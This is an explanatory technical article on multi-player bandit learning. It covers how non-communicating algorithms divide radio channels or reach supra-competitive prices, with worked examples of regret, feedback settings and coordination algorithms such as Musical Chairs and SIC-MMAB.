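# Collusion and cooperation among learning agents that share a multi-armed bandit and cannot communicate

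## What is a shared bandit, and what would collusion on it mean?

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among fixed options whose average payoffs the learner does not know. In each round, the learner picks one option, or *arm*, and sees only that arm's payoff. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can learn which one pays best only by playing them. Online recommendation systems use the model to decide what to show people, and an arm can also be a radio channel or a price.

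In a shared bandit, several learners choose from the same arms at the same time, and each one's reward depends on what the others chose. The learners discussed here exchange no messages, and some are programs with no representation of a rival. They can still settle on an arrangement that gives all of them higher rewards than competitive play would. Engineers want this among radio devices, which waste transmissions when they crowd onto one channel, but competition authorities fear it among sellers, because the arrangement there is a high price.

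### One learner

*A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes the standard single-player model before adding more players. In this model, each of K arms gives a random reward between 0 and 1, and each arm's mean reward stays the same from round to round. The learner has to balance exploration (trying arms to find out what rewards they give) against exploitation (playing the arm that looks best so far).

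A learner that purely exploits, always picking the arm with the better average so far, can easily get stuck on the worse arm. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives 1 with probability 0.5, and each gives 0 otherwise. The learner tries each arm once. One time in five, A gives 0 and B gives 1. From then on B's average stays above zero while A's stays at zero, so the learner never picks A again and averages 0.1 less per round than it would by playing A.

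That loss, called regret, is the total reward the best arm would have given over T rounds minus the reward the learner got. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but not if it grows in proportion to T. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that for any rule that does well on every problem of this kind, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T.

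Epsilon-greedy adds random exploration to the greedy rule. With probability ε the learner picks an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the best average so far. If ε stays at 0.1 and there are two arms, the learner keeps picking the worse one in at least one round in twenty on average, so regret grows in proportion to T. If ε instead shrinks over time, following the schedule ε = (K log t / t)^(1/3) in round t, regret grows more slowly, roughly as T^(2/3).

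UCB, short for upper confidence bound, explores without any randomness. In round t the learner plays the arm with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has played that arm. The second term is a bonus for being little tried. Say that after 100 rounds one arm has an average of 0.6 over 80 plays and another has 0.5 over 20 plays. The bonuses are about 0.34 and 0.68, the totals 0.94 and 1.18, and the learner goes back to the arm with the lower average. Some versions replace ln t with a constant. Either way, two UCB learners with identical histories make identical choices, apart from ties.

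Explore-then-commit works like an A/B test. The learner samples all the arms for a set number of rounds, either at random or in a fixed cycle, and from then on plays only the arm with the highest average reward. It is the easiest of these rules to analyse but the worst at recovering from a misleading sample, which commits the learner to the wrong arm permanently. A more gradual variant drops each arm as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough.

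EXP3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) suits a world where payoffs do not hold still. Each arm k has a weight w that grows exponentially with its estimated past payoffs, and the learner draws an arm at random with probability

(1 − ε) · w(k) / (sum of all weights) + ε/K.

The last term gives every arm some chance of being chosen. Since the learner sees only one payoff a round, it has to correct for how seldom it tries some arms. It divides the payoff it sees by the probability with which it chose that arm, and records 0 for the others. If an arm has a payoff of 0.5 and the learner chooses it with probability 0.1, the learner records 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves that with this version, the average loss per round against the best fixed arm goes to zero even when an adversary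 chooses the payoffs to hurt the learner.

No deterministic rule can match that guarantee. An adversary who can predict the learner's next choice can set that arm's payoff to 0 and every other arm's to 1, so the learner earns nothing. Some arm must have gone unplayed in at least half of the T rounds, and always playing it would have earned at least T/2. Rivals in a market do not usually try to ruin a learner this way, but their choices do change its payoffs. The standard guarantees for epsilon-greedy, UCB and explore-then-commit assume that each arm's payoff distribution stays fixed.

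### Many learners on the same arms

The arms can tie the players together in two quite different ways.

The first example comes from radio. Licence holders leave many frequency bands idle much of the time, and engineers have long hoped that other devices could learn to use the gaps. A single device can treat this as an ordinary bandit in which each channel is an arm. Boursier and Perchet describe a trial in Rennes, France, in which a device on a real low-power network used UCB to choose among three channels. Within 129 transmissions, it had twice the transmission rate of devices that chose at random.

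When several devices learn at once, they also interfere with each other. In the channel game, M players choose among K channels, where K is at least M. A player alone on a channel receives that channel's reward for the round. If two or more players pick the same channel, they collide and each receives zero, so the players do best on different channels.

For example, two devices might share three channels with average rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The joint optimum, the combination of choices with the highest total reward, puts one device on each of the two better channels, for an average total of 1.5 a round. If both devices learn that the first channel is best and choose it, they collide and receive nothing. If each flips a coin between the two better channels, they collide half the time and receive an average total of 0.75 a round.

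A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no single player gains by changing its own. In this example the joint optimum is one: the device on the 0.6 channel would like the 0.9 channel, but moving there would cause a collision. So nobody has a reason to break up a good division once it exists. The hard part is reaching it, when neither device can tell the other which channel to take. (What a device can observe, such as whether a zero came from a collision or from a bad channel, makes a large difference to how hard.)

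An equilibrium can divide the channels badly when they suit some players better than others. Suppose device A would get 0.9 on the first channel and 0.8 on the second, while device B would get 0.9 and 0.1. With A on the first channel and B on the second, neither gains by moving, and the total is 1.0. Swapping them would raise the total to 1.7.

In pricing, by contrast, sellers do best together by choosing the *same* arm, the high price, but each gains by undercutting the other. Economists were proposing bandit rules for setting prices as early as 1974, and online shops have made them practical, since a seller can post a price, see the profit, and adjust. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) reduce this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in which individual and joint interest conflict. Each of two sellers chooses a high or a low price, and a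 seller's payoff is as follows.

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices high** | β | 0 |
| **Seller prices low** | 1 | γ |

The payoffs satisfy 1 > β > γ > 0. If the rival prices high, the low price earns 1 instead of β. If the rival prices low, the low price earns γ instead of 0. The low price is better in both cases, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to price low. Each then earns γ, although both would earn β if they both priced high.

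Two high prices earn 2β in total, while one high and one low price earn 1, so two high prices are the joint optimum only if β is above one half. Douglas and colleagues do not impose that condition, and their results also cover cases where it does not hold.

The sellers in their model do not see any of this table. Each has two arms and a record of its own payoffs, but no information that it is playing a game.

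### A market with numbers

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two prices. A richer example, with demand figures from the simulations of Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, shows where payoffs of that shape come from. Two sellers offer similar products and have no costs, so revenue is profit. If a seller charges p and its rival charges q, the seller sells

2.5 − p + 0.4q

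units. Raising its own price costs it customers, and some of those customers go to the rival. Wu and Zeevi add random noise to demand, and their sellers fit a demand curve to past sales instead of keeping an average for each price, but the two benchmarks come from the noiseless formula.

For the Nash price, hold the rival's price q fixed and choose p to maximise p(2.5 − p + 0.4q). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2.5 − 2p + 0.4q = 0, or

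p = 1.25 + 0.2q.

This is the seller's best response. In equilibrium both sellers play their best response, and since they are identical, p = q. Then 0.8p = 1.25, so p = 1.5625. Each sells 1.5625 units and earns about 2.44.

The joint optimum maximises the sum of the two revenues. Raising p sends customers to the rival, whose revenue rises by 0.4q per unit increase in p, and this gain now counts towards the total. The condition becomes 2.5 − 2p + 0.8q = 0. Setting p = q gives 1.2p = 2.5, so p is about 2.083. Each seller sells 1.25 units and earns about 2.60.

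When both sellers charge one third more, each earns less than 7 per cent more revenue. A seller can gain a similar amount by undercutting the other. If its rival charges 2.083, a seller's best response is about 1.667, which earns it 2.78 and cuts the rival's revenue to 2.26. "Joint" covers only the two sellers and leaves out buyers, who lose from the higher price.

This market becomes a bandit if each seller has a short list of prices as its arms. If the list contains only the two benchmark prices, a seller earns 2.60 when both price high, 2.44 when both price low, 2.77 when it alone prices low and 2.17 when it alone prices high. Rescaling these payoffs so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 gives the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with β = 8/11 (about 0.73) and γ = 5/11 (about 0.45).

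In both examples, "Nash equilibrium" refers to a single round of the game. A repeated game has many more equilibria. For example, two sellers can sustain a high price if each threatens a price war should the other undercut, because neither then gains by deviating. Hartline defines competitive prices as those in the single-round equilibrium, and Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, report that research on pricing algorithms generally uses the same baseline. A price above that baseline is supra-competitive, regardless of what sustains it.

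### Whose regret?

With one learner, regret has an obvious meaning. With several it splits in two.

Team regret is the total payoff the players lose compared with playing the joint optimum from the start. If U* is their total payoff per round at the joint optimum, team regret after T rounds is T·U* minus their total earnings. Work on the channel game uses this measure because the goal there is to make the whole network run well. The measure also applies to markets, where low team regret means the sellers came close to a perfect cartel. In *Modelling Cournot Games as Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits*, Taywade, Harrison and Bagh (2022) let simulated firms learn how much to produce, and subtracted the firms' joint profit from what a cartel would have made.

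External regret belongs to one player. It is what that player lost compared with its best single fixed arm, given what the others actually did:

(payoff of the best fixed arm against the others' actual choices) − (payoff the player received).

A "no-regret" rule is one whose external regret per round goes to zero. EXP3 is an example.

External regret and team regret can rank the same outcomes in opposite order. In 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.4, two sellers who always price low earn 40 each. Neither has any external regret, because pricing high against a rival who prices low would have earned nothing. But together they earned 80 when they could have earned 160, so team regret is 80. If both always price high, team regret is zero, but each earns 80 and could have earned 100 by always pricing low against the same rival, so each has an external regret of 20.

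The second calculation assumes that the rival would have charged the same 100 high prices even while losing all its sales. A rival that learns might have cut its price within a few rounds, and the seller would then have earned far less than 100. External regret, by definition, does not account for such reactions.

Papers on pricing sometimes define regret against a stricter benchmark. Wu and Zeevi compare a seller with a hypothetical seller that plays the best response in every round, which no fixed price can beat. In their demand model, keeping this regret low for all sellers amounts to keeping all prices close to the Nash price.

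### What "collusion" refers to

In everyday use, collusion means an agreement. Bichler and colleagues mention poster sellers in Britain who formed a cartel and used simple pricing software to carry out their agreement to coordinate prices on Amazon. Economists also speak of tacit collusion, in which firms reach a similar result without any agreement, because each recognises that its profit depends on what the others do.

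"Algorithmic collusion" has an even looser meaning. Bichler and colleagues use it when learning algorithms produce prices above the Nash equilibrium without being programmed to. This definition is based on outcomes, so it can be checked against the price without examining what keeps the price up. Douglas and colleagues use a similar definition. In their model, two sellers have learned to collude if, from some time on, both sellers' averages always rank the high price above the low one. This criterion concerns the sellers' estimates, not how often both prices are high. They call the behaviour "seemingly collusive" to avoid implying that it was unlawful.

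The narrower sense concerns conduct. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that US antitrust law does not currently reach programs that arrive at collusion on their own, and proposes a way to make such collusion unlawful. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises his view as requiring more than high prices: there must be a strategy that rewards a rival for keeping its price up and punishes it for cutting. The threat must also be credible, which *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) explains to mean that carrying out the punishment is in the punisher's own interest under the scheme.

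Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, adds that collusion requires at least two participants. He considers a model in which one seller draws prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts, while the other learns the best response. Prices end up well above the competitive level, but the second seller is doing just what a competitive seller should. Hartline therefore calls the outcome non-competitive but not collusive.

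The definitions can give different answers for the market above. Suppose both sellers charge 2.083 every month. If each would answer a price cut with a cut of its own, and that prospect deters both from cutting, they are colluding under either definition. But each may instead have recorded better profits at 2.083 than at the other prices it tried, with no data on its rival. Only the outcome-based definition counts that as collusion. Douglas and colleagues call it naive collusion, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) calls high prices from algorithms without memory of past prices "spurious". Researchers still disagree about whether such cases should be called collusion. Below, "collusion" means prices above the Nash equilibrium, however they came about, unless stated otherwise.

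Collusion in this sense comes in degrees. One common measure, the surplus-capture ratio, rescales a seller's long-run average revenue so that the Nash revenue is 0 and the revenue at the joint optimum is 1. If both sellers in the example charge 1.80, each earns about 2.56, a ratio of 0.70, although 1.80 is less than halfway from the Nash price of 1.5625 to the jointly optimal price of 2.083. Once prices pass the joint optimum, raising them further lowers the ratio. If both sellers charge 2.50, each earns 2.50 and the ratio is 0.36.

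## What can each learner observe, and what must be agreed beforehand?

Suppose that in the channel game a free channel gives a reward of 1 and a channel busy with outside traffic gives 0. A player that receives 0 may have collided with another player or found the channel busy, and how much it can learn from that 0 depends on what else it can detect.

### Four kinds of feedback

In their survey, Boursier and Perchet distinguish four settings.

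| Setting | What the player observes | What it cannot tell about its own channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Full sensing** | Whether it collided, and what the channel would have paid a lone player | Nothing is hidden |
| **Statistic sensing** | What the channel would have paid a lone player, and its own reward | Whether other players were there when the channel was busy |
| **Collision sensing** | Whether it collided, and its own reward | Whether the channel was free when it collided |
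| **No sensing** | Its own reward | Whether a 0 came from a collision or a busy channel |

In none of these settings does a player see what the others earned, or which channels they chose when they were not on its own. A collision also looks the same whether it involved one other player or five. (*Meet Me at the Arm* (2025), which deals with arms that several players can share, describes richer feedback: whether anyone else is on the arm, or exactly how many.)

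What a learner can observe depends on the kind of radio it uses. *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2017) connects statistic sensing with devices that borrow licensed bands and listen for the licence holder before transmitting. If the band is free and the transmission still fails, another learner must have been there. No sensing describes cheap connected sensors, which transmit without listening and wait for an acknowledgement from a base station. If none comes, the cause may be outside traffic or another learner. The device in the Rennes trial learned this way.

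This ambiguity can badly mislead a player. In the earlier example, suppose two devices choose at random among three channels with means 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A device on the 0.9 channel is alone two times in three, so it succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts, the same rate it would get on the 0.6 channel if there were no other device. Five in six of its zeros on the 0.9 channel involve a collision, compared with fewer than half on the 0.3 channel.

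Lugosi and Mehrabian (2018), in *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information*, gave the first guarantees for this setting. Their players choose channels at random and divide each channel's average reward by the probability of being alone on it, which is (1 − 1/K)^(M−1) for M players and K channels. In the example, this probability is 2/3, so an average reward of 0.6 is corrected to 0.9. The correction works only if the player knows M and the others are still choosing at random. A player that has identified the best channels therefore keeps choosing at random for a further 24 times as long as it took to identify them, to avoid distorting slower players' estimates.

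A player can also infer a collision from a long run of zeros. On a channel with mean μ, a lone player sees log(T)/μ zeros in a row with probability at most 1/T. For T = 1 million rounds, that means waiting 28 rounds if μ is 0.5, but nearly 1,400 if μ is 0.01. To know how long to wait, the player needs a lower bound on μ. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (Huang, Combes and Trinh, 2021) removes this requirement by having the players first settle on one good channel for their signals.

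A player that sees only its own rewards can still detect collisions if no channel ever gives a lone player a reward of exactly 0, because every 0 is then a collision. Boursier and Perchet (2018) point out in *SIC-MMAB* that the no-sensing setting is then equivalent to collision sensing.

### What "no communication" leaves in place

In this literature, "no communication" usually means that the players have no separate channel for messages. Nayyar, Kalathil and Jain (2015), in *On Regret-Optimal Learning in Decentralized Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits*, say that players may still signal through their choices, with arm 1 standing for a 0 and arm 2 for a 1, though they lose reward by doing so. The phrase also doesn't rule out arrangements made before the first round.

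The most common prior agreement is that every player will run the same algorithm. Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, call their algorithm communication-free, but prove its guarantees only when every player runs it. A separate problem is that a player may depart from the common algorithm for its own gain. *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (2020) proves that this problem has no general solution without sensing.

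Most algorithms also assume a common clock, with all players starting in the same round and staying to the end. SIC-MMAB depends heavily on this, because its players pass information by colliding at prearranged times, and a player that has miscounted the rounds will misread the messages. Boursier and Perchet, who proposed SIC-MMAB, call the assumption unrealistic. In one European radio band, for example, devices may transmit only 1 per cent of the time, so few are active in any given round. Rosenski and colleagues have a version of their algorithm for players who come and go, but it uses a shared clock to restart everyone together.

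*Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not require players to start at the same time. Its players do not signal to each other, because newcomers would disrupt the signals by colliding at the wrong moments. Each player explores the channels that seem unoccupied, settles on a good one, and occasionally tries the occupied ones in case somebody has left. The drawback is that team regret grows roughly as √T instead of log T. Players must still be able to detect collisions, and they must know an upper limit on how many of them are active at once. That limit can be no more than half the number of channels.

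Players may also need a common numbering of the arms. If they are to move through the arms in order, "arm 3" has to mean the same arm to all of them. Purely random choice works just as well when each player has their own numbering.

Giving each player a distinct rank from 1 to M settles which channel it uses. Player 3 can take the third-best channel, or the players can rotate through the best M channels in a fixed order. Without ranks or some randomness, identical players keep making the same choices. Besson and Kaufmann note that players that all follow standard UCB mostly end up colliding on the best channel.

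Finally, the players may share random numbers, for instance by starting their random-number generators from the same seed. Boursier and Perchet's survey describes an algorithm by Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke that assumes a known M, ranks and shared random numbers. Under these assumptions, its players very probably never collide.

The table compares what the main results require. All of them assume that the players run identical software, and all except the last assume that the players start at the same time. Most also assume that players know the number of rounds T, but this assumption is easy to relax.

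| Result | Feedback | Also needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Besson and Kaufmann | Statistic sensing | M |
| Rosenski and colleagues | Collision sensing | A lower bound on the gap between the M-th best channel and the next |
| Boursier and Perchet, SIC-MMAB | Collision sensing | Common numbering |
| Lugosi and Mehrabian | No sensing | M |
| Huang and colleagues | No sensing | Common numbering |
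| Bubeck and colleagues | Collisions not used | M, ranks, shared random numbers |
| Fan and colleagues | Collision sensing | An upper limit on the number of active players |

### Counting the others

The number of players, M, matters because the players should divide the best M channels among themselves. If they overestimate M, someone settles for a poor channel, and if they underestimate it, they collide. Players that can detect collisions can work out M for themselves.

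Suppose all M players choose uniformly at random among K channels. Each of the other M − 1 players misses a given player's channel with probability 1 − 1/K, so that player collides at a rate of

1 − (1 − 1/K)^(M−1).

With ten channels and a collision rate of 0.271, the player is alone 0.729 of the time. Since 0.729 is 0.9 cubed, there are three others, and M is 4. In general,

M = 1 + log(1 − collision rate) / log(1 − 1/K),

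rounded to the nearest whole number.

Rosenski and colleagues prove that K² log(2/δ)/0.02 rounds are enough to get M exactly right with probability 1 − δ, which is about 26,500 rounds for ten channels and 99 per cent confidence. Their bound has to cover every possible M, so it is cautious for four players. In that case, the estimate is right if the measured rate is within 0.037 of the true one, and the same kind of calculation gives only about 1,900 rounds.

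SIC-MMAB counts the players much faster by using the shared clock and channel numbering. The players first choose channels at random for K log T rounds (139 for ten channels and a million rounds), to settle on different ones. They then move through the channels on a fixed schedule in which the players who began on channels k and k′ collide in step k + k′. Suppose three players begin on channels 2, 5 and 7. The player from channel 5 collides in steps 7 and 12. It subtracts 5 from each and learns that the others began on 2 and 7, so there are three players and it is second in order. The schedule takes 2K steps and gives every player both M and a rank, so the players don't need to be given either beforehand.

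Under no sensing, players cannot learn the number of players, M, as easily by choosing channels at random. With ten channels, a success rate of 0.729 fits a channel with mean 0.729 and no other players, a mean of 0.81 and one other player, or a mean of 0.9 and two others. A player can still rank the channels, since collisions reduce all the success rates by the same factor, but it does not know how many of the top channels the players should use.

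### How much regret is unavoidable

Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand worked out in 1987 how well a single controller could do if it picked M arms in every round and saw all the rewards. Players without a controller cannot do better, so the result also limits them. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2015), in *Optimal Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, state it for rewards of 0 or 1. If a method does well on every problem of this kind, its team regret must in the long run be at least log T times the sum, over every arm k outside the best M, of

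(μ_M − μ_k) / kl(μ_k, μ_M).

Here μ_M is the mean of the M-th best arm, μ_k is the mean of arm k, and

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

with natural logarithms. This quantity measures how quickly rewards from an arm with mean p show that its mean is not q. It is small when p and q are close, because telling them apart then takes many samples.

Suppose two players share three arms with means 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Only the 0.5 arm is outside the best two, and kl(0.5, 0.8) is about 0.223. Over a million rounds, log T is 13.8, so the players between them have to try the 0.5 arm about 13.8/0.223 = 62 times. Each trial loses at least 0.3 in expected reward, since at best it replaces a play of the 0.8 arm. The bound is therefore 1.34 log T, or about 18.6, out of the 1.7 million that the joint optimum would earn. (Boursier and Perchet's survey prints the two arguments of kl in the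 opposite order, which would give 1.56 log T, or 21.5.) If the worst arm had a mean of 0.75, each trial would lose only 0.05, but the players would need almost 1,900 trials, and the bound would rise to 94.

Players without a controller can pool their measurements through deliberate collisions, and Boursier and Perchet proved that SIC-MMAB, which does this, gets within a constant factor of the controller's bound. Besson and Kaufmann had originally argued that players without a controller must lose M times as much, because each has to test the bad arms for itself, but they published a correction in 2019. According to Boursier and Perchet's survey, the extra factor M holds only for algorithms that make no use of collisions. With that factor, both players in the example would need 62 trials, and the bound would double to 37.1.

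Both figures leave out the regret from collisions, which Besson and Kaufmann set to zero in their proof. In their simulations, the bad arms were not the main source of regret. A bound specific to the no-sensing setting would presumably have to include collisions, and *Meet Me at the Arm* lists such bounds as an open problem. The calculation also assumes that the same channels are good for all players. If the good channels differ between players, even a controller has to learn about every pairing of player and channel, and on some problems its regret grows at least in proportion to K × M × log T.

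### What a seller can see

A seller that sees only its own sales has much the same problem as a radio with no sensing. In the two-seller market described earlier, a seller charging 2.083 sells 1.25 units if its rival charges the same, and 1.04 if its rival charges the Nash price. When demand is noisy, a month with sales of 1.04 could mean that the rival cut its price or that demand was low.

Many real sellers can look up their rivals' posted prices. A seller that includes those prices in its demand estimate (an "informed" seller) can tell the two explanations apart, but one that uses only its own price (an "oblivious" seller) cannot. Sellers who can see posted prices learn more about their rivals' choices than learners in any of the four radio settings, because they see which arm each rival chose in every round.

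A seller cannot see its rivals' profits, however. When it is undercut, it also cannot see what its high price would have earned if the rival had matched it. It can measure that profit only in rounds when both prices are high. By contrast, a radio with full sensing still knows after a collision what reward it would have received alone on the channel.

Sellers also need fewer prior arrangements. Radios need ranks or randomness because they have to end up on different arms. If two radios run the same UCB rule, break ties the same way and have identical histories, they collide in every round and never earn anything. Two sellers under the same conditions always charge the same price, so neither ever undercuts the other, and each compares the profit when both charge a high price with the profit when both charge a low one. A radio manufacturer can install a common clock and common software. Competing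 sellers who arranged this between themselves would be communicating, but they could also end up with the same software and timing by buying the same pricing program and letting it update prices every midnight.

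## How can learners divide the options without sending messages?

Suppose two devices run the same UCB rule, and both take the lower-numbered channel when two channels tie. Neither has any data at first, so both choose channel 1, collide and record a 0. Their records are still identical, so both try channel 2 next and collide again. Soon every channel has an average of 0 for both devices, and they keep moving through the channels together forever. They earn nothing, so if the channels have mean rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, team regret grows by 1.5 every round.

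To divide the channels, the players have to behave differently from each other. Giving each player a rank would solve this, but someone has to assign the ranks beforehand, so most research is on methods that need less preparation.

### Breaking ties at random

The obvious fix is to let each player break ties at random. Besson and Kaufmann studied this version under the name Selfish. Each player runs UCB on its own rewards and treats a collision as a reward of 0. A channel that another player often uses gives many zeros, so its average falls and the players tend to move to different channels. Selfish requires neither sensing nor knowledge of the number of players. In simulations with nine channels, it usually did better than an older method that used both.

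It can still fail badly. Take two players and two channels that pay either 1 or 0. Half the time the players start on different channels, and in the second round they swap, because each has one channel left to try. Suppose channel 1 pays 1 both times and channel 2 pays 0 both times. Each player now has one success on channel 1 and one failure on channel 2. Their records are identical, so both choose channel 1 and collide. The collision adds the same 0 to both records, which therefore stay identical. Counting the mirror-image case as well, the probability of this start is

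½ · [μ₁²(1 − μ₂)² + μ₂²(1 − μ₁)²],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean rewards. For means of 0.9 and 0.1 this is 0.328, and Besson and Kaufmann counted 325 failures in 1,000 simulated runs. (They list a third channel with mean 0.5, but the formula covers only two.)

After such a start, random tie-breaking can separate the players only if two channels later have exactly equal UCB values. In their survey, Boursier and Perchet report a proof that Selfish has regret proportional to T on a machine that calculates with infinite precision. Whether this also holds on real computers, which round their numbers, is an open question.

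Failures were rarer with KL-UCB, a variant that uses the kl quantity defined earlier to set each channel's bonus. With two players and channels of mean 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, 17 of 1,000 runs lost at least one unit of reward per round over 5,000 rounds. Failures like these can be hard to see in an average. If one run in a thousand loses a full unit every round, the average regret after 5,000 rounds rises by only 5.

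*A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits Without Collision Sensing* (2021) adds randomness to the KL-UCB version of Selfish. In its simulations, the new rule beat every known algorithm for players who cannot sense collisions, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. The paper conjectures that the rule's regret is logarithmic but does not prove it. Methods with proven guarantees can be very slow by comparison. For two players and three channels with a wide gap, one of Lugosi and Mehrabian's algorithms would spend more than 1.2 million of 2 million rounds exploring.

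### Musical Chairs

Rosenski and colleagues use randomness more directly, in a routine called Musical Chairs. The players first explore until each knows M and which M channels are best. They then divide these channels among themselves as follows.

1. Every player without a seat picks one of the M best channels at random.
2. A player that does not collide takes that channel as its seat. It plays the channel from then on, even if others collide with it later.
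3. Players that collided go back to step 1.

With three players and three channels, the first round has 27 equally likely combinations of choices. In 6 of them, the players all choose different channels and the division is complete. In 18, one player is alone on a channel and keeps it, while the other two collide. In the remaining 3, all the players collide and nobody keeps a channel.

Once one player has a seat, the other two still choose among all three channels, because they don't know which one is taken. Of their 9 combinations, 2 give both players a seat, 4 give one player a seat, and 3 give neither a seat. When only one player is left, it finds the free channel one time in three, so it needs 3 more rounds on average. With two players left, the expected number of further rounds E₂ satisfies

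E₂ = 1 + (4/9) · 3 + (3/9) · E₂,

which gives 3.5. From the start, with all three players looking for a seat,

E₃ = 1 + (18/27) · 3.5 + (3/27) · E₃,

which gives 3.75. The players therefore reach a full division in 3.75 rounds on average.

The rule that a player keeps its seat speeds up the division. In an older routine, a player gives up its channel whenever another player collides with it. The chance of completing the division is then 2/9 in every round, so the average number of rounds rises to 4.5.

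For larger groups, Rosenski and colleagues prove that a player needs at most about 7.4 × M rounds on average to settle on a channel of its own, where M is the number of players. Identifying the M best channels takes much longer. With nine channels, a gap of 0.1 between the M-th best channel and the next, and 90 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 116,000 rounds of random exploration. Besson and Kaufmann tried the algorithm on such a problem for 123,456 rounds, and it performed poorly even though they gave it the exact gap.

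The total regret in Rosenski and colleagues' theorem does not grow with T. This is compatible with the logarithmic lower bound because the theorem excludes the cases in which players misjudge the channels. Those cases have a fixed probability δ, and in them the players may lose reward in every remaining round. To reduce δ to 1/T, the players must explore for a time proportional to log T.

Besson and Kaufmann's algorithm, MCTopM, has no separate exploration phase. Each player keeps a list of the M channels with the highest UCB values and tries to settle on one of them. If its channel drops off the list, the player moves to a listed channel that had a lower UCB value than the old one in the previous round. This restriction limits how often players move, which saves energy because a radio has to reconfigure its hardware to change channels. Besson and Kaufmann prove that regret, collisions and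 channel changes grow only logarithmically.

The original Musical Chairs routine is still in use. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) applies it to a continuous range of options, which players first divide into cells. Once they have a common list of good cells, they use the routine to settle on separate ones.

Players can use the routine even if they cannot detect collisions. In Lugosi and Mehrabian's version, a player settles on a channel only after receiving a positive reward from it, which proves that the player was alone there. Settling takes longer on poor channels, where even a lone player often receives 0.

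### Taking turns on the good channels

The Musical Chairs algorithm can permanently leave one device on a channel with a mean reward of 0.9 and another on one with a mean of 0.6. Team regret then stops growing, but the first device earns 50 per cent more on average than the second.

Players can avoid this by rotating. Liu and Zhao proposed in 2010 that players move through the M best channels in the same order, each one step behind another. In the example, the two devices swap channels every round, so each averages 0.75 and the total stays at 1.5. The players need a common clock and distinct ranks, but once each has settled on a separate channel, they can work out their ranks from their channel numbers. They also need to use the same order, because players who follow their own rankings may collide if they disagree about which channel is best.

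Neither method works well when the same channel is worth different amounts to different players. In the earlier example, device A would get 0.9 on the first channel and 0.8 on the second, while device B would get 0.9 and 0.1. The total is 1.7 if A takes the second channel and B the first, but 1.0 if they swap. Musical Chairs is equally likely to produce either division, and rotation alternates between them, for an average of 1.35.

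Letting players propose swaps doesn't solve this either. Boursier and Perchet's survey describes algorithms in which a player occasionally offers to trade places with the player on the channel it prefers. If A holds the first channel, B will ask to swap, but A will refuse because it would lose 0.1. A cannot tell from the request that B would gain 0.8.

### Game of Thrones

*Game of Thrones* (Bistritz and Leshem, 2018) presents an algorithm that lets such players reach the best division using only collisions. It repeats three phases, in which the players estimate their own rewards on each channel, search for a good division, and then use the one they found.

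During the search, each player has a current channel and is either "content" or "discontent". A content player nearly always plays its current channel, but with a small probability it tries another. If it plays its current channel without colliding, it stays content and keeps that channel. A discontent player chooses a channel at random.

After a collision, a player becomes discontent. After trying a channel without a collision, it adopts that channel and becomes content with probability

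(u / u_max) · ε^(u_max − u),

where u is its estimated reward there, u_max is its estimated reward on its best channel, and ε is a small number. Otherwise it remains or becomes discontent.

With ε = 0.01, device A becomes content with probability 1 on the first channel and 0.56 on the second. For device B, the probabilities are 1 and 0.003. When both are discontent and happen to choose different channels, they are about 200 times as likely to settle into the better division, with A on the second channel and B on the first, as into the worse one. They can also escape the worse division, because if a content device tries the other's channel, the collision makes both discontent and the search starts again.

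If the search is long enough, the players spend most of it in the best division. Each player then uses the channel on which it was content most often. Team regret grows only slightly faster than log T, but according to Boursier and Perchet's survey, it depends heavily on the other features of the problem. The random process takes a long time to settle, and a good choice of ε depends on how much better the best division is than the next best, which the players don't know.

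### Collisions as bits

In *SIC-MMAB*, Boursier and Perchet use collisions to send numbers. The players first get their ranks through the procedure described earlier, and each rank has its own channel for receiving messages. They then alternate between exploring and reporting.

To explore, the players rotate through the channels without colliding. Each player tries every channel once in the first phase, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. Then they take turns reporting. The receiver stays on its own channel, and the sender either collides with it there to send a 1 or stays on its own channel to send a 0. The other players avoid the receiver's channel.

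For example, after three phases a player has tried each channel seven times. Suppose it succeeded six times on channel 3. The player sends 6 in binary, which is 110, starting with the last digit. It stays off the receiver's channel for one round and then collides with the receiver in the next two. The receiver adds 2 and 4 and records six successes. When everyone has reported, all players have the same data. They drop channels that are clearly not among the best M and assign those that clearly are.

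These reports take up little of the total time in the long run because each exploration phase is twice as long as the one before, while the reported numbers grow by only one binary digit each time. With four players and ten channels, and no channel yet dropped or assigned, the first ten phases take 10,230 rounds of exploring and 6,600 of reporting. After sixteen phases, the totals are 655,350 and 16,320. The reporting time rises steeply with the number of players, since each player reports to every other.

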